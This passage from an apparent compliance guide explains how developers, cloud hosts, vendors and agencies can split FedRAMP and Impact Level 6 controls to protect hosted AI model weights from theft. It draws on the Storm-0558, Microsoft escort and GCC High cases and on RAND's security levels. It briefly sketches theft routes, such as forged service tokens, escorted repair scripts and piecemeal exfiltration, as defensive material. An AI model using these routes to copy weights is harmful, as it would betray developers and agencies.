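Part of the answer is to let the developer monitor access to its weights without being able to alter the model. The developer could receive alerts when someone opens or copies the weights, and the department would keep control over every new version. The developer could then notice a theft without having the power that the government feared. Neither the court record nor OpenAI's published terms describe such an arrangement, so a developer that wants one will have to negotiate it with the host and the agency.

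## Write the rows that concern the weights

The NIST catalog has no control for model weights, so their protection has to go into rows that people usually write with other information in mind. In an invented example, a cloud host offers a one-terabyte model through a managed service certified at Class D, and an application vendor builds a document tool on that service. The agency is a military command that first uses the tool on low-sensitivity procurement files and later wants to use it on Secret ones. The model's developer can't log in to the host's servers.

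It helps to trace the file before writing any rows. The developer uploads it to an account that the host controls, and the host moves it to a model store. Each server that runs the model copies the file to a local disk and then into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the computing. Backups may also hold copies, and so may crash dumps, which are snapshots of memory that engineers use to diagnose failures. The vendor's software and the command's analysts only send requests and receive answers, so neither needs to open the file.

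### Decide who gets each row

One option is to assign each row to the party with technical access. In this example that is nearly always the host, which runs the store, the servers and the network. An assessor can test such a row because the host can implement the control. But a theft would harm the developer more than the host, so the host may do only what its certification requires.

A developer assigned the row has a strong reason to do the work because it bears most of the loss, but it can't change permissions on a server it can't reach. Giving the developer access would add insiders to watch.

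The row can also name both parties, as long as it gives them different tasks. For SI-7, which covers integrity checks, only the developer knows which file is genuine, so it computes and signs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The host has to compare the file with that hash when a server loads it, because the developer can't. FedRAMP accepts hashes under a related control, CM-14, when digital signatures aren't available, so an unusual file format doesn't justify skipping the check. The check protects the command from a tampered model, but it can't detect theft, since copying a file doesn't change its hash.

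Three questions settle most rows:

1. Who could do this tomorrow without asking anyone for access? That party gets the task.
2. Who loses most if nobody does it? That party sets the standard and receives the evidence.
3. If the answers differ, which contract connects the two parties? Cite it in the row. Without one, the party that bears the loss can't enforce anything.

The third question is often the hardest. In the example, the command has a contract with the vendor, the vendor with the host, and the host with the developer. A promise the command wants from the developer has to pass through all three contracts.

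### The matrix at Class D

The official matrix has no column for the developer, so the "Developer" column below would be an annex, backed by the developer's contract with the host. FedRAMP's High template includes every control in the table except AC-3(2), which is marked with an asterisk. FedRAMP's current list, *Access Control (AC)*, omits AC-3(2) from every class. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* includes SC-7(10) only in Class D, so the matrix for a Class C service would normally lack that row too.

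| Control | Developer | Cloud host | Application vendor | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Receives the list of who can read the weights | Limits reading to named staff and service accounts | Lets its software call the model but not open the file | Decides which employees may use the tool |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization* | Names the actions that need two people | Blocks those actions until a second person approves | No task | No task |
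| AU-6, log review | Receives alerts about unexplained reads | Reviews logs of the model store and its keys | Reviews the tool's logs | Reviews its own users' activity |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | States what its serving software needs | Blocks everything else on servers that load the weights | Controls software on its own servers | Controls software on its own devices |
| IR-6, incident reporting | Keeps a security contact on call | Reports suspected theft to the developer, vendor and agency | Passes reports between host and agency | Reports suspicious activity to the vendor |
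| MP-6, media sanitization | Says when the host must delete a version | Erases disks, backups and crash dumps | Erases the requests and answers it stored | Erases its own devices |
| PE-3, physical access | No task | Guards the data center | Inherits the host's protection | Inherits it too, but guards its own offices |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Screens staff who deliver new versions | Screens staff who can read the weights | Screens staff who run the tool | Screens its users |
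| SA-9, external services | Puts its terms in the contract with the host | Applies those terms to its subcontractors | Checks that the host's service is certified | Puts its terms in the contract with the vendor |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration prevention | Approves the test plan | Limits and tests what can leave the store and servers | Caps each user's requests | Tells the vendor about planned bulk use |
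| SC-12 and SC-28, keys and stored data | Encrypts the file for delivery | Encrypts each copy and restricts use of the keys | Encrypts the requests and answers it stores | Manages keys to its own files, if the service allows |
| SI-7, integrity checks | Signs the file's fingerprint | Checks it whenever a server loads the model | Records which version answered | Confirms that it approved that version |

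The host has a task in all twelve rows. PE-3 needs the least rewriting because a locked door protects every disk behind it. The most attention should go to controls whose usual entry can be true and complete even when the weights are exposed.

### Who can read the file: AC-6 and AC-3(2)

In an ordinary AC-6 entry, the host states that it assigns access by role and gives staff only what their work requires. Databricks lists AC-6 among the agency's sign-on duties, which concern who may use the platform. Both entries could be accurate even if several hundred of the host's engineers can read the model store, because each engineer's job arguably requires that access.

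FedRAMP's form for AC-6 has no parameter to fill in, so a writer can complete it without naming any files. AC-3(11) would be more useful because it restricts access to repositories that hold specified types of information, but it isn't in any FedRAMP baseline. The best substitute in the High baseline is CM-12, information location, which requires the host to document where specified information is and which users have access to the systems that hold it. FedRAMP's guidance for CM-12 refers to the scope rules, which are built around agency data, but the host can specify the weights as well, and it then has to produce the list that the developer needs.

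The list should separate permission to open the weights file from permission to run the model, which far more people need. It should also include service accounts, backup administrators and anyone who can change permissions, because people who can grant themselves access effectively have it. Only the host can compile this list. A dated export of permissions from the live system proves the list is right if the two match, but a written policy doesn't.

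Even a short list contains people who could act alone. AC-3(2) requires a second person to approve specified actions. In commentary reprinted by Thiergart and colleagues, NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion less likely. Because FedRAMP doesn't require the control, the developer has to get it through its contract. The contract could require a second person's approval for copying the weights out of the store, changing who can read them or use their keys, and turning off the logs. Loading the model shouldn't require this approval, since servers restart automatically at all hours. NIST also cautions against delays when public safety depends on an immediate response, but exporting a model is rarely that urgent. An assessor can test the control by watching an administrator try to copy a dummy file alone.

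### Who notices a read: AU-6

AU-6 requires someone to review logs for unusual activity and report what they find. The organization decides how often to do this, what counts as unusual and who gets the report. The logs that Databricks has agencies monitor mostly cover their own accounts and workspaces. On a managed model service, the command's logs would likewise show what its own analysts did, but not whether one of the host's engineers had opened the weights.

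Only the host can record every read of the weights, and the High baseline doesn't clearly require it to. AC-6(9) covers the use of privileged functions, but a host might not count reading a file as one. AU-10 requires proof of who did what, and FedRAMP's minimum list of actions for it is adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Copying the weights to another machine is arguably sending, but opening them isn't on the list. The matrix should therefore state that the host logs every read of the weights.

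Those reads are easier to review than most activity because they follow a pattern. Suppose 40 servers start in one day and each loads the model once from the store. The log should show 40 full reads, all by the same service account. A 41st read needs an explanation, and so does any read by a person's account. The host can automate the comparison of reads to server starts and send the developer an alert that contains no agency data.

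To test the alert, a reviewer can have an engineer open the file without warning the monitoring team, then time how long the alert takes to reach the developer. The row also needs its own deadline for investigating an unexplained read, because FedRAMP treats log review as vulnerability detection and sets vulnerability deadlines partly by the harm to customers. A read that threatens only the weights could otherwise wait.

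### Which programs can touch the weights: CM-7(5)

CM-7(5) requires a server to block every program that isn't on an approved list. A host could meet this with one company-wide list. Databricks includes the control among those the agency supports by monitoring logs and responding to alerts.

A company-wide list inevitably includes tools that have legitimate uses but could also copy the weights, such as file-copying programs, debuggers and backup tools. Programs that run other code are a bigger problem. If Python is on the list, for instance, an intruder can write a Python script that reads the weight file. To account for this, NIST's commentary suggests that organizations can approve individual scripts and libraries as well as whole programs.

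Servers that load the weights therefore need a separate, much shorter list, limited to the essential parts of the operating system, the software that serves the model and the monitoring tools. They don't need a backup tool, because a failed server can reload the model from the store. If the developer wrote the serving software, it knows best what that software requires, but only the host can enforce the list.

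An assessor should try to run an unapproved program and a common copying tool on a server set up like the live ones. Any working list will probably block the unapproved program. If the copying tool runs, the server is still using its general list.

### What can leave: SC-7(10)

SC-7(10) requires the host to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of information) and to test that it can. The host now chooses how often to test, because FedRAMP has dropped most of its preset values.

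The host has to watch how much data leaves and where it goes, because many of the firewalls and data-loss tools that an ordinary entry might cite look for recognizable content, such as Social Security numbers or classification markings. Weights have no such content, and after a thief encrypts them they look like any other encrypted traffic. The model store should have no route to the outside. A server that answers requests has to send data out, but the host can compare the amount sent with the number of answers the server gave. If the server sends far more data than its answers would need, someone may be sending out pieces of the weights file.

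The host controls these exits, so only the host can do this work. The vendor's cap on requests makes it harder to imitate the model from its answers, but it doesn't stop an administrator from copying the weight file.

For evidence, the host can make a one-terabyte dummy file of random data and try to get it out, first all at once and then in small pieces over several weeks. It should try this from both the store and a running server. The developer needs to know how many gigabytes got out before someone stopped the transfer, not just whether the test passed or failed.

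A host that moves from Rev5 to 20x might no longer be required to run exfiltration tests. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked SC-7(10) to a 20x indicator on restricting network traffic. The indicator calls for continual review of how systems limit inbound and outbound traffic, but doesn't mention exfiltration tests. The developer's contract should require these tests under either route.

### Stored weights and weights in memory: SC-28 and SC-12

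A host can satisfy SC-28, which covers stored information, by encrypting its disks. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder takes over an account with permission to read them, because the storage system decrypts them automatically for that account.

Disk encryption also no longer protects the weights once a server decrypts them to run the model, and SC-28 doesn't apply to data in use. Thiergart and colleagues point out that this makes the accelerators attractive targets for physical attack.

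The developer needs the host to add two protections. One is a stricter rule on keys, which the host can record under SC-12. Only the serving software's account should be able to decrypt the weights, and only on a server that has passed attestation, a cryptographic check of its identity and the software it is running. The other is hardware that prevents the server's administrators from accessing the accelerators' memory. The host chooses the hardware and turns this feature on, but is limited to what chipmakers sell. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. The row should therefore state which attackers the feature is meant to stop, because "confidential computing enabled" could mean protection from a curious administrator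 but not from someone who can physically tamper with the server.

Customer-managed keys, which many cloud services offer, don't solve this. The command can use them to encrypt its own files, but not the weights, because the host's other customers use the same weights.

The developer could hold the key that decrypts the weights and release it to each server that passes attestation. The developer would then have its own record of every load, and could stop the model from starting by withholding the key. A military command might reject that arrangement after the dispute over whether Anthropic could disable Claude. As a compromise, the host could hold the key and send the developer a record of each use of the key.

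The evidence for this row is the key's permission list, a log of the key's use matched against server starts, and a failed attempt by a storage administrator to decrypt the file. For memory protection, the assessor should also see attestation results from running servers.

### Two bad rows and their corrections

This invented entry for incident reporting looks harmless:

> **IR-6:** Shared. Provider and customer report security incidents according to applicable policy.

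It doesn't say who calls whom, or how soon. It also relies on "applicable policy", and under FedRAMP's policy the host may owe the agency no report if a thief takes the weights but leaves agency data alone. Databricks does better in its own table, where it tells customers to report incidents to it through a support ticket or a web form. That entry covers only reports from the agency to Databricks, though. A corrected row for the example could read:

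> **IR-6:** The host phones the developer's security contact within four hours of suspecting that anyone has opened or copied the weights without permission, even if agency data is safe. It tells the vendor within the same four hours, and the vendor tells the agency within two more hours. The agency reports suspicious activity to the vendor, which tells the host. *Basis:* incident clauses in all three contracts. *Evidence:* records of a yearly drill.

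The four hours are only an example, and the parties have to negotiate the real number. In that negotiation, the developer can cite IR-6(3), supply chain coordination, a control in FedRAMP's High baseline under which an organization shares information about an incident with the suppliers of the affected components. The developer can argue that it supplied the weights and should be told if they are stolen. The host could reply that the control exists to help suppliers fix faulty products, and that nothing is wrong with the stolen file. Under either reading, the control sets no deadline.

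Deletion often gets an entry like this one:

> **MP-6:** Inherited. The host sanitizes all media containing customer data before disposal.

The developer's weights aren't customer data, so the host could keep this promise and still throw away a readable disk full of them. The entry also covers only disposal. An old version of the model might stay for years on a disk that remains in use. FedRAMP's 20x indicator on removing unwanted data has the same limit, because it mentions only federal customer data. A better row names the copies:

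> **MP-6:** When the developer withdraws a version or the agreement ends, the host deletes the weights from the model store, server disks, backups and crash dumps within 30 days and destroys their encryption keys. Before reusing or discarding a disk that held weights, the host erases it to the standard applied to the agency's most sensitive data. *Basis:* the host's contract with the developer. *Evidence:* a signed inventory of every copy, with deletion dates.

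The inventory can't prove that nobody kept an unlisted copy. The developer can reduce that doubt by comparing the inventory with the AU-6 logs, which should show the time of each copy and the account that made it.

### What changes at Impact Level 6

When the command wants to use the tool on Secret files, most rows of the matrix change, some because the department adds requirements and others because the developer is outside the classified network.

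| Control | Change for the weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | None | Clearances don't settle who needs to read the weights |
| AC-3(2)* | Possible | The overlay for classified systems could add it |
| AU-6 | Department defenders also monitor | Detailed alerts may be classified |
| CM-7(5) | New serving software arrives more slowly | It has to cross onto the Secret network |
| IR-6 | The host has one hour to report to the department | Reports travel over secure channels that the developer may lack |
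| MP-6 | The developer can't inspect or take back a disk | The disk stays Secret until someone sanitizes it |
| PE-3 | The host uses dedicated equipment in an approved facility | The building holds Secret data |
| PS-3 | Host staff with access are US citizens with clearances | Their work gives them access to Secret systems |
| SA-9 | Contractors who manage the command's systems follow its rules | DISA treats them as acting for the command |
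| SC-7(10) | An official approves transfers to less classified networks | Secret data could leave with them |
| SC-12 and SC-28 | The command needs an NSA-evaluated service if the host manages its keys | The keys protect Secret data |
| SI-7 | The host checks the fingerprint again after transfer | Someone could alter the file on the way |

The stronger entries mostly belong to the host and the command. The developer's written tasks are largely the same, but it can no longer carry out some of them. Because the details of an alert may be classified, the AU-6 and IR-6 rows need a recipient with a clearance. If the developer has no cleared employee, the command's security officer could review the evidence and send the developer an unclassified notice. The command should agree in writing to check the host's work on the developer's behalf, because its own authorization doesn't require this.

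Controlling its own keys doesn't give the command control of the weights, which in a managed service stay in the host's store, encrypted under the host's keys.

The classified overlay determines whether Level 6 adds AC-3(2), and someone still has to check it. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, an unofficial lookup page, is a quick place to start. It lists 65 access controls for the department's clouds, compared with 50 in Class D, and shows the impact levels for each, but it describes itself as a reference tool rather than an authoritative source. If the overlay doesn't include AC-3(2), the two-person rule still depends on the developer's contract.

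A matrix copied from the Class D package will also lack rows for some controls written with classified systems in mind. SC-7(26), for example, prohibits connecting a classified national security system directly to an external network without an approved boundary device. SC-12(2) requires the organization to choose between key management that meets the federal civilian standard and key management that NSA has approved. Neither control is in a FedRAMP baseline. The author should add any such rows that the overlay requires before assigning tasks, and then ask the same three questions about each.

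## Test whether the inherited controls hold

When the command in the example inherits a control, it relies on the host to carry it out and on an assessor to confirm that the host has done so. Several failures at authorized clouds help a reviewer judge how reliable that confirmation is.

### What the assessor examines

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires every provider at Class B or above to have an independent assessment at least once a year. The assessor first verifies that the provider has built what it documented, then validates that it works. For a firewall, the provider would show the assessor the blocking rules, then figures on the traffic those rules have blocked. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots.

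FedRAMP requires an assessor to cover 101 of a Rev5 Class D provider's 409 controls every year. The assessor can rotate through the others, as long as each one is covered within three years. A control that fails must be included in the next assessment. FedRAMP recommends testing all the controls every year but doesn't require it.

The annual list includes most of the controls in the example matrix, such as AC-6 (least privilege), AU-6 (log review) and SC-12 (key management). It omits MP-6, PS-3, IR-6 and SC-7(10). Because SC-7(10) is missing, a host could go three years without an independent test of whether someone can send a large file out of its network. The list also omits CM-12, the baseline's best source for a list of who can read the weights.

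Providers may also test a representative sample if they explain how they chose it. Sampling makes sense for a thousand identical servers, but a host may have only one model store, which a sample could easily miss. On the 20x route, FedRAMP requires a yearly assessment of all the broader Key Security Indicators.

### What the customer sees

The provider gives its evidence to the assessor, while the agency gets the assessor's summary of each control in the provider's Security Decision Record. FedRAMP wants these summaries to explain what the assessor examined, what evidence supported the result, and where a measure failed or remained in dispute. The assessor must also check that the provider hasn't changed the meaning of the summaries. An agency that wants the permission list or test log behind a summary has to ask for it.

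Between assessments, the agency receives a report every three months. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the report to cover major changes and accepted vulnerabilities. The report must also cover reportable incidents or attest that none occurred. Class D providers must also hold a quarterly meeting, and agencies must review every report. The grace period for existing Rev5 providers ends on October 1, 2027.

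A theft that does not affect agency data may not be reportable, so the host could truthfully attest that it had no reportable incidents in a quarter when a frontier model's weights were stolen. The developer may not be at the quarterly meeting to ask about it, because FedRAMP advises providers not to invite third parties unless they have specific relevance. A developer could argue that it is relevant, but the host decides whom to invite.

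### The stolen signing key

In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token identifying the user and signs it with a secret key. Other services accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever holds the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

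In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, traces the break-in to a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The intruders used a stolen key that dated from 2016 and that Microsoft had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. The stolen key should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open government and business mailboxes too. The intruders reached 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

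The State and Commerce departments had relied on Microsoft to manage its keys, which SC-12 covers, and to reject forged tokens. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorized GCC, the Microsoft government cloud involved. The board found that federal requirements didn't consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so a provider could have met them with a weak system.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written a custom alert based on a log of who opened which mailbox, and it had that log only because the department paid for a premium license. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, but it lacked the logs to settle the question and still had no answer when the board finished its review in March 2024.

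Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the token check and issued new keys from a system it considered safer. The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. It also wanted FedRAMP to re-examine older authorizations, hold special reviews of high-impact services and require logs of the provider's own access to sensitive business data.

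On a model service, a similar key might let a thief pose as the service account that loads the weights, and the extra read would be found only by comparing reads with server starts. A customer would have little chance of discovering this itself, as the State Department did, because it normally can't see into the host's model store the way a department can see into its own mailboxes.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

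ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department required people with access to its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. So Microsoft placed a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, between the engineer and the system. The engineer filed a ticket, met the escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort entered into the government cloud. The arrangement covered systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5.

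The relevant control is MA-5, which covers maintenance personnel. NIST's guidance called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified, but many of Microsoft's had only the clearance. One staffing company advertised the job at $18 an hour and listed technical skills as preferred, not required. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

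Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that requests went through an internal review. No public evidence shows that the engineers misused the arrangement, although an escort who couldn't understand the commands might not have noticed misuse.

DISA accepted this control for the Defense Department after reviewing a 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan, which ProPublica obtained, said that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", but it didn't mention that some of those personnel were foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessment firm it paid, but not directly to federal officials. The company maintains that it disclosed the arrangement. Military customers that relied on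 DISA's review had even less chance of finding out who was filing the tickets.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. The Department of Defense sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered a third-party audit of the escort program, including the code that Chinese nationals had submitted. ProPublica reported that the department changed its cloud requirements in September 2025. Escorted workers must now come from "non-adversarial countries", and their escorts must understand the technology involved. Logs must identify the worker and the escort, their countries of origin and the commands they ran. A law signed that December bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's clouds. ProPublica asked that month about the status of the department's inquiries and got no response.

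The same method could expose weights. An engineer could send a script that was labeled as a repair but also copied the model file, and an unqualified escort would run it from an authorized account. At Impact Level 6, the host's staff must be cleared citizens, which rules out this arrangement but doesn't ensure that whoever approves a command understands it.

### GCC High and the missing diagrams

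The third case involves missing evidence, with no known break-in. GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. After an outside assessor reviewed it, the Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for a final check.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams that showed how data moved through each service and where it was encrypted. The diagrams would have supported SC-8, the control on protecting data in transit. Microsoft said the full request was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. According to ProPublica, they never got enough detail to move on to the next service. Its account is based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical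 sessions. FedRAMP then ended the process and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted authorization.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and repaired them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, mainly because refusing would have affected agencies that already used the product. The authorization came with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

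Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it has since met the conditions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' findings. The second is partly reasonable, since a provider can't easily satisfy a request with no agreed format. However, reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

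Nearly everyone in the process could cite someone else's review. Microsoft argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Other agencies took the department's approval as a sign that the service met federal standards. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed to do a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire didn't answer questions. The General Services Administration now says that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to decide, not to determine whether a service is secure enough.

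### How well agencies do their part

That puts much of the burden on agencies, whose record is mixed. Around 2020, GAO found that agency reviews of cloud packages were sometimes poor. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP later authorized many of these packages despite missing details. Agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and FedRAMP, with about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, can't do much of it for them.

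The Justice Department's experience shows how an agency can miss a breach of its own rules. Its policy allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the written plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, though it says it told department officials about them before 2020. But a department employee said officials learned of the China-based engineers from ProPublica's reporting. ProPublica found that China-based staff had also helped maintain GCC, which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used.

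An agency can also do its review properly and still receive false evidence. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty, and the department hasn't charged Accenture. If the allegations are true, even an assessor who watched the live system could have been misled.

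In 2023, the State Department rightly investigated a warning that could have been routine. An equally careful agency would need the host's cooperation to monitor hosted model weights.

### One failure, many systems

One failure at the host can affect every system that inherits controls from it. The stolen key, combined with the flaw in Microsoft's token check, could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. A strong password gave State Department employees no protection, because the forged token bypassed the password check.

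The case for inheritance is that specialists can do this work better than each agency could alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives good evidence for this from other cloud providers. Google records many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject a forged token that isn't among them. AWS derives narrow signing keys and signs each request so that it can authorize only one specific action. Few agencies could build and maintain such systems.

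A rough calculation suggests that sharing a host can protect weights even more than it protects agency data. Suppose 50 agencies each run their own copy of a model, and each has an independent 2 percent annual chance of a breach. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If one host with a 1 percent annual chance of a breach serves all 50, the risk to the weights falls to 1 percent. The average number of agencies breached each year falls only from 1 to 0.5, and any breach affects all 50 at once. Because a thief needs only one copy, the developer should usually prefer one well-guarded store to many ordinary ones.

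The invented figures assume that the host's risk stays the same as its store becomes more valuable. But a foreign intelligence service has reason to try harder to break into a host that holds several developers' models, and a single breach could expose them all. The figures also assume that the host is good at the control. Microsoft was a specialist too, and the board concluded that its security culture was inadequate. Two hosts can both report SC-12 as in place even if one replaces its keys automatically and the other has stopped replacing them.

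Inheritance can also make a system look better defended than it is. If the host, vendor and agency all list access control in their plans, a reader may count three barriers. But if they all use the host's identity system, one key stolen from it could defeat all three. For weights, a second barrier has to work even when the first fails. For example, the host could store the decryption key in separate hardware that doesn't accept the identity system's tokens, or block large transfers no matter which account requests them.

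### Would continuing evidence have caught these failures?

The 2026 rules call for more frequent and more direct evidence than the old ones, and this would probably have helped most with the signing key. One of FedRAMP's 20x indicators calls for automated, regular key replacement and continuing review of the process. Microsoft replaced the keys in its consumer system by hand and then stopped replacing them, so the system would have failed an honest check. Under Rev5, an assessor would have to look at SC-12 every year. The board believes the key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had replaced it on schedule.

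But someone would have had to check the consumer service that the stolen key belonged to. Microsoft's engineers didn't know the key could open government mailboxes, so they could reasonably have left that service out of a government assessment, even under the new rule that includes anything likely to affect agency data. A dashboard reporting the age of every government key would have shown no problem. Finding the flaw would have required someone to try a consumer token on a government account.

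Continuing evidence would have been less useful for detecting the escorts. MA-5 isn't on the list of controls tested every year, so up to three years could pass between tests. The quarterly reports have no required entry for who maintains the system or from where, so filing them more often wouldn't help. Automated checks of permissions would have found only cleared Americans, because the escorts entered the commands from their own accounts. The logs that the Defense Department now requires would expose the practice, but the department wrote that requirement after journalists had described the problem.

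In the GCC High case, the new rules would have made the gap harder to overlook, but they wouldn't have removed the pressure to authorize the service. FedRAMP now requires a complete package at the initial application, with implementation, validation and assessment information for each requirement. An assessor who couldn't trace the encryption would have to report that where agencies could read it. But reviewers had already found the gap under the old rules, and FedRAMP authorized the service because agencies depended on it. An agency that might have to refuse a host should decide before it installs the model and comes to depend on that host.

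### Questions to ask before accepting inheritance

A reviewer can ask the host these questions. If the agency has no contract with the host, the reviewer can ask through the vendor, and the developer can ask under its own contract.

1. **Which keys and accounts could give someone access to the weights?** Include signing keys in the identity system, and ask for each key's age and the date the host last replaced one.
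2. **Does the government service share an identity or management system with the commercial one?** If so, ask when someone last tried a commercial credential on the government model store, and what happened.
3. **Who can cause a command to run on a server that holds weights?** Count engineers who work through an escort, and ask for their employers and locations. Pick a few sessions from the log and have the escort explain what the commands did.
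4. **When did an assessor last test the model store itself?** Ask separately about SC-7(10), MP-6, PS-3 and MA-5, which can wait three years. If the assessor used a sample, find out whether the store was in it.
5. **What couldn't the assessor see?** Ask for every disputed result and missing document, and for the host's explanation. A diagram of every place where the weights are stored or decrypted is a reasonable minimum.
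6. **Who would notice a theft first, and from which log?** If the host expects customers to notice, ask which customer can see reads of the weights.
7. **How long does the host keep those logs?** An investigator may need to trace a theft that happened years earlier. The board's standard for signing keys, at least two years after expiry, is a sensible starting point for the keys that protect weights.
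8. **If this control failed tonight, what would still stop someone from copying the file?** The answer should name a barrier that doesn't depend on the failed control.

The host may refuse to answer some of these questions for security reasons. It can still show the evidence under a nondisclosure agreement or let the assessor confirm the answer in writing. If it does neither, the reviewer should mark the row "unverified" instead of "inherited", so that the official who signs the ATO knows which risk the agency is accepting.

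## Compare the result with the protection proposed for frontier weights

A host could answer all eight of those questions well and still leave the reviewer unsure which attackers its controls would stop. FedRAMP and Impact Level 6 base their requirements on the government's information and the harm that its loss would do. RAND's study of weight security (2024) instead defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should keep from stealing the weights.

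| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Lone professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | World-famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
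| SL5 | Leading state hackers on top-priority operations | The few operations that matter most to the most capable states |

None of RAND's security levels requires a system to stop every attack. An SL4 system should "likely" stop most standard state operations. For SL5, it need only be plausible to claim that the system would stop most top-priority state operations.

SL4 and SL5 may involve the same states, but a state puts far more effort into an SL5 attack. RAND describes the institutions at SL4 as able to run operations at that level more than 100 times a year. For scale, it cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard aims at SL5, compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

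"Theft by a capable state" could therefore mean either level. The command needs SL4 if a foreign intelligence service treats the procurement model as one target among many, and SL5 if that country's leaders decide the model could change the balance of power. The command can't tell in advance which it will face, and that may change with each new version of the model.

### How RAND built the scale

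RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest included government security specialists, security experts from industry and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and a review of published work, RAND listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, from attacking outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It kept a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts vouched that it had been used secretly, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely.

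The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally put a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if an attack scored 1 for crime syndicates and 3 for intelligence agencies, the countermeasure would go in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for attackers in the first three levels but feasible for those in SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the resulting lists, which it calls benchmarks, in further rounds of consultation.

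The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defenses, so they don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a government cloud. Each score also covers a single operation, so a state that tries many times has a better chance than its score indicates.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some called unnecessary or impractical. Nearly all of them supported confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it.

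### Where the government's standards fit

RAND includes several government standards in its benchmarks, each as one item on a longer list. Counting every entry in its summary tables once gives these totals:

| Level | Measures added | Government standards among them |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 40 | NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | 41 | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | 17 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |

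NIST SP 800-171 covers contractors' own systems that hold controlled unclassified information. CMMC Level 3 is the Defense Department's top certification for contractors that must defend such information against persistent, skilled attackers. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material that the government restricts beyond ordinary classification. For FedRAMP High, RAND asks only for comparable controls, so a developer could meet that item without a certificate.

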